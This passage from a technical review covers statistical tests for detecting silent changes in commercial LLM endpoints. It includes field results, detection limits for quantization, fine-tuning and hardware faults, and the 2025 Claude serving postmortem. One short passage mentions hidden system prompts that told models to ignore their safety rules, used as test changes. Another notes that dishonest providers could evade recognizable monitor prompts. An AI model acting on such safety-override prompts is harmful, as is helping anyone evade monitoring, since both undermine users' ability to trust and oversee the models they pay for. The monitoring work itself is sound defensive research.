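where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws from the same samples. This has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The system adds up the results over all prompts and finds a p-value by permutation.

### What each test needs from an endpoint

The table gives the number of requests in one check, using the settings from the experiments above.

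| Test | What the operator needs | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 10 |
| Border inputs | Text, at a temperature near zero | 15 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the reference model's weights | 100 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 |
| Small benchmark | Text and an answer key | 1,000 |

Logprob tracking is impossible on most endpoints because they don't return logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues queried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter in 2025, 710 responded, and 164 of those (23 percent) returned logprobs. Providers can also restrict access at any time. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. At GPT-4.1's prices, this minimum makes each logprob request about twelve times as expensive.

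Text-only tests work on more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 OpenRouter endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73 percent of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76 percent, and paying for reasoning tokens on models that always produce them raised it to 78 percent. The sample excluded free and expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the largest commercial models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the test could not observe the first token.

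Researchers are still developing text-only tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost one for relays, services that pass a customer's requests to someone else's model.

### Comparing the tests on TinyChange

Comparing tests fairly requires models with known changes of many sizes. Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange for this purpose. It makes 58 altered versions of any open model by fine-tuning the model for between 1 and 512 steps (with or without LoRA), deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The strength of each type of change increases in powers of two. The fine-tuning data consists of real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the resulting changes hard to detect.

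They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to create realistic run-to-run variation. They compared every altered version with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times. Each comparison used ten responses per prompt from each side.

They summarize the results by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a real change has a higher test statistic than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

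| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark (MMLU algebra) | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the small benchmark overlap, so logprob tracking's lead in accuracy is uncertain, but the benchmark costs more than 2,000 times as much.

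The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices, and the token counts imply only one response per prompt each hour. Ten new responses per prompt each hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking. A monitor can avoid the extra cost by reusing responses from earlier hours.

Chauvin and colleagues left border inputs out of that comparison but tested them in a second experiment, with nine models and a wider range of changes. Border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks of 15 requests each. Model Equality Testing improved considerably when rerun at a temperature of zero, so much of its low score in the first experiment came from sampling at a temperature of 1, the setting that Gao and colleagues had used. At zero, it reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year, but only 0.61 when limited to the $2.20 budget.

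An AUC depends heavily on the mix of changes in the benchmark, and it doesn't show on its own how a test will perform in an hourly monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. A test that always detected the largest 83 percent of changes and guessed at the rest would score 0.915. A test that separated every change from normal variation equally well, but imperfectly, could have the same score. If the operator allowed one false alarm in 1,000 checks, that second test would detect only about one change in eight. TinyChange also contains no quantized models or hardware faults.

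### Setting the alarm threshold

A 5 percent level is reasonable for a single test but not for continuous monitoring. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so hourly tests at this level give

$$8{,}760 \times 0.05 = 438$$

false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. To get only one a year, the operator must lower the level to 1/8,760, or about 0.0001. For a permutation test, this requires at least nine responses on each side, since eight cannot produce a p-value that low, and tens of thousands of random splits.

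*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as change-point detection. The data follow one distribution until some unknown time and a different one afterwards, and a rule determines when to raise an alarm. The operator wants a long average time between false alarms and a short delay after a real change, but a stricter threshold lengthens both.

In their field study of logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues used thresholds on $S$ instead of p-values to decide on alarms. Each hour they computed $S$ between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if $S$ was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average, with the average and standard deviation calculated over 100 readings. The 12-standard-deviation threshold prevents constant alarms on endpoints with noisy logprobs, and the fixed minimum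 excludes tiny shifts on very steady ones.

This rule is strict, because an $S$ of 1.0 means that the logprobs moved by 1 nat on average, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing each probability by about 2.7. Many of the changes in TinyChange would produce a much smaller $S$. The rule also compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss a drift spread over several weeks. An operator can detect such drift by also comparing each day with the original baseline.

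A cumulative-sum chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as an alternative, can detect smaller shifts by adding up evidence over time. Let $x_t$ be the latest reading, for example the distance between this hour's logprobs and the baseline average, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the normal average and standard deviation of such readings. The chart starts at $C_0 = 0$ and updates every hour:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

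The operator gets an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero when readings are normal. With $k = 0.5$, readings that are 1.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9 standard deviations above normal give sums of 0.7, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.9. No single reading is remarkable, but the sum keeps growing if readings stay this high on average.

If the readings are independent and roughly normal, a threshold $h$ of about 7.2 gives one false alarm a year and detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 15 hours on average. A rule that tests each reading separately, with the same false alarm rate, needs a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations and takes more than 11 days on average to detect the same shift. Real readings are not independent, because traffic rises and falls over the day, so the operator should set $h$ by running the chart on several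 weeks of baseline data.

Stability Monitor also accumulates evidence, through e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. One standard way to get it from a p-value is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

so that a p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.5 and a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1. If every new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier ones were, the product of all of them has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 on an unchanged endpoint, however long the monitoring lasts. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row give a product of 39 and would raise an alarm. The guarantee may fail if all the p-values come from comparisons with the same baseline, as they do in Stability Monitor until an alarm resets it, because an unusual baseline makes every later sample look slightly different. Leshin and colleagues saw no false alarms in their controlled tests, and a larger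 baseline sample would reduce the risk.

### Results from commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues applied the strict rule above to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. A company using ten such endpoints could expect eight or nine conspicuous changes a year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
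|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0.0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because their weights are published. Differences between providers are harder to interpret because the threshold rises with an endpoint's variation, so a change that triggers an alarm on a steady endpoint may go undetected on a noisy one.

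Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the earlier changes, and none confirmed a cause. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On one Chutes endpoint, the token names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably altered only the tokenizer.

Border inputs have been tested over a shorter period. Before the survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues searched a separate set of 93 and selected 53 with at least one border input. They checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change as persistent if the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. The distance is 0.5 when an endpoint that chose evenly between two tokens starts always returning one of them. On an unchanged endpoint, five such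 evenly tied pairs would all appear to make this change in the same check about once in 1,000 checks, so seeing it four days in a row is very unlikely to be chance.

Eight endpoints met this standard. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model twice the size. Customers who missed the notice would have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

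In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's published weights. To avoid penalizing a provider for a common choice of precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 did, some by a wide margin. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, as measured by MMD. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar even on the most expensive endpoint. Together AI passed every test, and the three researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded that company.

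In November 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for Kimi K2, an open model, but none at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot. Alarms this frequent may mean that the provider was sending requests to a changing mix of machines, in which case no single baseline describes the endpoint. A month later, the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed.

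## Which changes output monitoring detects and which it misses

In field studies of commercial endpoints, nobody outside the provider knows how many changes went undetected, so researchers have to change a model themselves and then run the test to find out what a monitor misses. They have done this for quantization and fine-tuning, but for hardware faults they mostly have to rely on probability calculations. The table gives the likely result for an operator who has a good baseline and sends at most a few hundred requests.

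| Change | Full logits | Top-k logprobs | Text only | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | Detected | Probably detected | Often detected | Usually missed |
| 8-bit quantization | Detected | Probably detected with enough repeats | Usually missed | Missed |
| Full fine-tuning | Detected | Detected, even after one step | Usually detected with border inputs | Missed unless the change is large |
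| LoRA | Detected unless tiny | Short, gentle runs missed | Ordinary runs detected, gentle ones missed | Missed unless the change is large |
| Fault in one of many server groups | Detected if the test reaches that group while it is making errors | Usually missed | Usually missed | Missed |

### Quantization

Zhu and colleagues used their rank-based test and a version of Model Equality Testing to compare three open models with their 4-bit and 8-bit copies. Because a provider may send only some requests to a cheaper copy, they raised the copy's share of the answers from zero to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score nearly 1, and a useless one about 0.05, its false alarm rate. These are the scores for prompts from ordinary conversations.

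| Model | 4-bit, rank-based test | 4-bit, Model Equality Testing | 8-bit, rank-based test | 8-bit, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests were practically useless for detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. The results also depended on the prompts. For the 4-bit copy of Gemma, the rank-based test's score fell to 0.297 on mathematics problems and 0.136 on programming tasks. For the 8-bit copy of Llama, the score rose to 0.253 on mathematics problems.

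Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also had little success detecting 8-bit copies. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers identified the version correctly only 48.7 to 51.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time. Model Equality Testing detected quantized copies of the smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. Benchmark scores also changed little. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 percent. On GSM8K, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B scored 3.8 points below the original, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.7 points between the original's own runs.

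These results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose test detected 8-bit copies fairly well. Gao and colleagues computed p-values by drawing many extra samples from the reference model, while Cai and colleagues shuffled the samples they had, which can reduce the test's power. This difference may not explain the whole gap. An operator who has the weights can measure the detection rate for one model by quantizing it, running the test 100 times against the copy and counting the alarms.

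A calculation shows why 8-bit copies are so hard to detect from text. For small changes at a temperature of 1, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled token is about twice the KL divergence. To detect the change 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, even the best possible test therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{2\,\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{3.1}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

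tokens. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B with a KL of 0.0172 would take about 180 tokens, and an 8-bit copy with a KL of 0.001 would take 3,100. Zhu and colleagues' test collects at most 3,000 tokens from the endpoint. The formula also assumes that the tester already knows how each probability would shift, so real tests need considerably more text.

Logprobs should work better because they show the shift without the randomness of sampling. The typical logit shift is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 0.19 for the 4-bit copy and 0.045 for the 8-bit one. If logprobs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two averages of ten readings has a standard error of 0.009, so the shifts would be about 21 and 5 times the standard error.

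TinyChange cannot confirm that estimate because it contains no quantized models, and its results for deleted weights and random noise are only indirect evidence. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues deleted about one weight in 1,000, the smallest share they tried. The small benchmark reached that AUC only when they deleted one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only at half.

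Adding noise to a model's weights resembles quantization more closely than deleting weights does. If the largest weight in a group is 0.06, symmetric rounding gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0025 at 4 bits and 0.00014 at 8 bits. TinyChange adds noise with standard deviations from 0.00003 upwards, so it covers both sizes. Felicio found that compression changes the gap between leading tokens much as noise does, which supports the comparison. But some quantization recipes also round activations or the key-value cache, which noise in the weights does not imitate.

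Text can reveal much more if the operator also removes the randomness of sampling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that most serving engines sample a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$, scaled by the temperature, and choosing the largest total. If the provider and the operator use the same random seed, they get the same $g_i$, and the operator can calculate which token the reference model would have chosen. The score for a returned token $t$ is

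$$\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

For example, with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0 for tokens A, B and C, random numbers of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2, and a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and −0.2, so the reference model would choose B. The score is 0 if the endpoint returns B and 0.2 if it returns A. Rounding differences alone change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal. When the provider ran the correct model, over 98 percent of tokens matched.

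Averaged over 300 tokens, this score separated 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were also enough to detect an 8-bit key-value cache or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect for a larger Qwen model when the baseline included two types of GPU, which widened the normal variation. The method requires the model's weights, and the provider must usually share its seed. At a temperature of zero, no random numbers are used, so an operator can apply the method without a seed to any endpoint that serves an open model.

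### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning is easier to detect than 8-bit quantization, even when the test prompts have nothing to do with the training data. Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to distinguish models from copies fine-tuned for a single step, with an AUC of 0.87. Logprob tracking also detected single steps. Model Equality Testing needs more fine-tuning steps to detect a change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and tested it on Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the data, or 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were all code.

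LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect on TinyChange. Chauvin and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the weights of a small Qwen model, using the square root of the sum of squared changes.

| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3,000 |
| 16 | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,400 |
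| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA moved the weights about as far as full fine-tuning does in one step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a rank-8 LoRA update moves the weights less because it can reproduce at most the eight strongest directions of a full update. In TinyChange, LoRA also trains only the attention layers.

The way LoRA training starts adds to the difference. The matrix $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at small random values. If $G$ is the gradient for a weight matrix, one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta G$ in full fine-tuning. With a scaling factor of 1, LoRA's first step changes $B$ by $-\eta G A^{\top}$ and leaves $A$ alone, so the matrix changes by

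$$\Delta W = -\eta\,G A^{\top} A$$

This keeps only the part of $G$ that lies in the eight random directions in $A$, which are unlikely to be the strongest ones. Later steps also adjust $A$, and the gap narrows.

The results also depend on the learning rate, and people often train LoRA with a higher one than TinyChange's $10^{-6}$. Zhu and colleagues used $10^{-4}$, with a rank of 64 and batches of 32 examples. Their text-only test detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples, which is about 16 steps. The studies used different tests and models, but they suggest that an operator can expect to detect an ordinary LoRA run and may miss one that changes the weights very little.

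Some changes that don't alter the weights are even easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues added hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, and their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the scale used for quantized copies.

### Hardware faults among many servers

Quantization and fine-tuning affect every request, while a hardware fault affects only requests that reach the faulty machine. Suppose a provider runs a model on 1,000 GPUs in 125 groups of eight and sends each request to a random group. If one group is faulty, the endpoint's output distribution is

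$$Q = 0.992\,P + 0.008\,F$$

where $P$ is the distribution from healthy groups and $F$ the one from the faulty group. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.008 times the distance between $P$ and $F$, so it is at most 0.008. Even if the faulty group returned pure nonsense, no token's overall probability would change by more than 0.8 percentage points.

A monitor that sends 24 requests a day has a chance of $1-0.992^{24}$, or about 18 percent, of reaching the faulty group at least once. On all other days, its data come entirely from healthy machines, so the only possible alarm is a false one. At the 5 percent level, even a test that recognized every answer from the faulty group would raise an alarm on at most

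$$0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.05 \approx 22\%$$

of days. A 95 percent chance of reaching the group at least once takes about 373 requests, or 16 days of monitoring.

An intermittent fault takes much longer to find. If the faulty group makes an error on only one in 100 requests, a monitor needs about 37,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of encountering an error, which takes more than four years at 24 requests a day. Many errors also leave the text unchanged. If only one error in five alters it, a monitor that checks only the text needs five times as many requests.

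Cai and colleagues found the same dilution when they mixed answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models with answers from 8-bit quantized copies of those models. When the copies supplied 20 percent of the answers, the power of Model Equality Testing had fallen to about 5 percent, the same as its false alarm rate. That 20 percent share is 25 times the faulty group's share in the example, although a faulty machine may make much larger errors than an 8-bit copy.

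An operator with access to the servers can avoid dilution by sending test requests to each group separately. Customers usually can't do this because they can't choose which machine answers them. All the responses in a sample then come from the same group, so the full distance between $P$ and $F$ is visible. Ten requests to each of the 125 groups make 1,250 in total. At the 5 percent level, 125 tests would give about six false alarms per round, so the operator should lower the level to 0.05/125, or 0.0004. Ten responses per side are enough for a permutation test at that level. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers run logprob tracking internally, and testing each group separately would be a good way to do it. A group that passes may still have an intermittent fault, so these tests supplement the machine-level checks.

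### When averages hide gross errors

An average is good for detecting a small shift in every response, but poor for detecting a large error in a few. In the example with 125 groups, a fault that shifts a logprob in one group shifts the average by 1/125 of that amount. The number of requests needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting the fault from the average takes about 15,600 times as many requests in mixed traffic as in the faulty group alone. Checking each response separately takes only about 125 times as many.

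Permutation tests have a further problem with rare errors. Suppose one of 24 new responses has wildly wrong logprobs and the 24 baseline responses are normal. Every random split puts the bad response in one group or the other, so the shuffled samples differ about as much as the real ones and the p-value stays high. If $m$ of the new responses are equally bad, the p-value is roughly the chance that a random split puts all of them on the same side. For $m = 5$, this is

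$$2 \times \frac{24 \cdot 23 \cdot 22 \cdot 21 \cdot 20}{48 \cdot 47 \cdot 46 \cdot 45 \cdot 44} \approx 0.0496$$

So at least five responses must be bad before the p-value can fall below 5 percent. The fixed threshold of 1.0 that Chauvin and colleagues used in their field study has a similar limitation. One bad response in 24 would exceed it only if its logprobs were wrong by 24 nats on average.

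Karvonen and colleagues cap each token's score at a fixed value so that rare outliers don't dominate the average. The cap makes the test steadier when a change affects every answer, but it also gives a single gross error less weight. They describe alternative scores that give rare, large deviations more weight and can be somewhat better at finding rare bugs.

A simpler remedy is to look at the most extreme value as well as the average. An operator with the weights can calculate the reference probability of every returned token and investigate any that is practically impossible. If the endpoint samples at a temperature of 1 from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance that a correct token draw has a probability below $q$ is at most $Vq$, because there are at most $V$ such tokens. With 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,000 returned tokens to check, a limit of

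$$q = \frac{0.01}{1{,}000 \times 151{,}936} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-11}$$

keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent. Very improbable tokens usually have a much smaller total probability than this bound allows, so an operator can set a less extreme limit from baseline data. At a temperature of zero, every returned token should be the reference model's first choice or nearly tied with it. Rounding is unlikely to explain a token whose logit is a whole unit below the highest.

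One of the bugs that affected Claude in 2025 produced tokens of this kind. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it kept the software from sampling the most probable tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts or made obvious syntax errors in code. Customers can check for characters from an unexpected script, code that does not parse and long repetitions without access to the weights. A monitor that compares only logprobs could miss a sampling bug, because the software calculates the logits before it samples and they may be correct.

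These checks will not find plausible errors, such as the fluent but badly reasoned answers that Wen and colleagues got after flipping a few bits. A wrong digit in a calculation, for instance, may have a fairly high probability under the reference model. Finding such errors requires asking questions with known answers or repeating the computation.

### Detecting a change and detecting harm

An alarm from the one-letter prompt "x" shows that the output distribution changed for that prompt, but not which other behaviour changed or whether users will notice. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful answers. Their test detected both changes within the first pass through the data, but an operator could not have told from the alarm alone which one had occurred.

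A trivial change can also trigger a large alarm, as when the missing space made Model Equality Testing detect a difference in every trial. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions of a model with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The two were only moderately related, with an $R^2$ of 0.392, so distance accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs had a large distance but nearly equal accuracies, because both versions failed almost every problem. For instance, Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code where a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense. The distance reflected this real difference, which accuracy missed, but it could not be used to tell which version was better.

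An operator may also accept a harmful change after an alarm, because the standard safety questions don't include the rare prompts on which the new model misbehaves. Other harmful changes may not trigger an alarm. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends a response more probable, which might leave the first token unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most realistic changes alter the model's parameters and should show in the first token. A provider could also route only certain topics to a different model, which a monitor would miss if its prompts didn't cover those topics.

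Dishonest providers could evade monitors whose requests are easy to recognize, such as a request for one token after the letter "x" or a public benchmark question. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which are harder to spot, but they have not tried their test against a provider who knows how it works.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap, frequent test and investigating more thoroughly when it finds a change. Operators should also test important behaviour on a regular schedule, even when tracking finds no change. If 300 randomly chosen prompts of one kind produce no failures, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for that kind of prompt is below 1 percent. This result doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, so a system that answers questions about both drug doses and billing needs a separate set for each.

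## Finding the cause when a monitor reports a change

Many causes can change an endpoint's outputs and trigger an alarm. In August and September 2025, some users of Claude models got worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to a routing error, a configuration error and a compiler fault. Their symptoms could be mistaken for those of quantization, fine-tuning or failing hardware, though none of these was the cause.

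### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A routing error began on August 5, when about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for a planned feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

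The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. Some users therefore got many bad answers while others got none. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The configuration error reached the TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced the Thai and Chinese characters and the syntax errors mentioned earlier. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

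The compiler fault could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Karvonen and colleagues describe the foreign characters and the missing tokens as effects of one bug, but Anthropic attributes them to separate bugs.

Each fault produced symptoms that could have had another cause. The routing error initially affected a small share of requests, as a defective machine would. A foreign character in an English answer could also come from a flipped exponent bit. Losing the most probable token can leave text fluent but slightly worse, which might suggest careless quantization or fine-tuning.

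Anthropic's first diagnosis was incomplete. In a status notice quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of the serving software. In a later notice, which Willison also quoted, it reported separate bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5.

### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's software uses top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.99. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in 32-bit arithmetic, and Google's XLA compiler could run some operations in 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same most probable token were comparing numbers of different precision.

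If token A has a probability of 0.4412 and token B 0.4410, A ranks first in 32-bit precision. BF16 values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4414 and the tokens are tied. One operation may then rank A first while another ranks B first. According to Anthropic, disagreements of this kind sometimes eliminated the most probable token.

Mixed precision is common on other chips too. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that most of the important kernels on an NVIDIA A100 compute in 32 bits internally, even when the model nominally runs in 16 bits. Precision is lost mainly when a kernel reduces its result to 16 bits before passing it on.

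The damage is greatest when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066, removing A raises B to 0.871, and B was already a reasonable choice. But if the correct token has a probability of 0.99, removing it means the software has to choose among tokens with a combined probability of 0.01.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new sampling code that corrected the precision mismatch, and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

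The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The software used an approximate top-k operation to find the most probable tokens quickly. Such an operation may make mistakes about improbable tokens but should not miss the most probable ones. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k operation, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some other operations to 32 bits, which made the software slightly less efficient.

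### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic tests new versions on benchmarks and releases them to a small "canary" group first. Its benchmarks missed the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Faults that affect few requests also barely change an average score. A canary release can miss these faults because too few of its requests are affected, or because its traffic never produces the batch sizes that trigger them.

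Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The reports were also contradictory, because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. When complaints surged on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on production systems. It also added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticizes the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code automatically. The criticism is fair for the compiler fault, since a simple test could have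 compared approximate and exact top-k at many batch sizes. A unit test would not have caught the routing error, which a continuous test of the live service could have found.

### Later postmortems

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small problems but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A bug in constrained sampling, which forces outputs into a required format, could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, and affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Claude's foreign characters were a similar symptom with a different cause, so the symptom alone is not enough to identify the cause.

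Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes faults outside the model and its serving software. Claude Code lowered its default reasoning effort on March 4. From March 26, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, a new system prompt instructed the model to write less, which made its coding worse.

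Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a monitor that queried the API would have found no change while Claude Code users got worse answers. An operator should also send test requests through the product people use. All these accounts come from the providers, without independent confirmation.

### Confirming the alarm

After an alarm, the operator should first save the logs of the requests that triggered it, including which machine answered each one. The operator should then send new requests and run the test on those responses alone. If the monitor gives one false alarm a year and the second test has a 1 percent false alarm rate, an unchanged endpoint should fail both about once a century. This assumes the two tests are independent, which isn't true if both use the same unusual baseline.

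The new requests should come from separate sessions, because sticky routing could otherwise send all of them to one server. A clean second sample does not rule out a fault that affects few requests. If the logs contain a clearly wrong answer, the operator should keep investigating even when the answers to new requests look normal.

### Comparing weights, configuration and machines

The operator then hashes the weights on every machine, including any LoRA matrices and the copy in GPU memory, and compares the hashes with the baseline record. A different hash proves that the weights have changed. If the hashes match, the operator still has to check the rest of the system. Hashing the weights would not have revealed the configuration error or compiler fault at Anthropic.

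The configuration check should cover software versions, compiler options, sampling settings, the system prompt and routing rules, along with every change made shortly before the alarm. The operator should also compare the token IDs that reach the model. OpenAI's team found that its API had started adding two newline characters to some requests, and concluded that this did not affect performance. But even a harmless change to the input can alter logprobs and trigger an alarm.

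Next, the operator sends the same prompts directly to each machine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that different cards of the same GPU model returned identical bits when they ran the same weights and software, with the same batch size and the same split of the model across GPUs. If two machines that match in these ways return different bits, that is strong evidence of a fault or an unrecorded difference in configuration.

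Some integer-quantized models can return different logits for the same input, even on the same machine, because certain kernels add partial results in whatever order the GPU finishes them. In Cankaya's tests, a GPTQ copy of Qwen3 8B varied between runs with one kernel but not with another. Before concluding that a machine is faulty, the operator should repeat the test on it and on a healthy one.

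Testing each machine directly bypasses the router. If every machine answers correctly but the public endpoint does not, the cause is probably routing, caching or the way the product builds its prompts.

### Replaying requests on reference hardware

The operator can now replay a bad request on a trusted machine. For a bit-for-bit replay, Cankaya lists what the operator has to reproduce:

- the GPU model
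- the exact weights
- the division of the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Servers that mix prefill and decode in one batch must also record each request's phase and length. For sampled answers, the operator also needs the temperature, other sampling settings and random seed.

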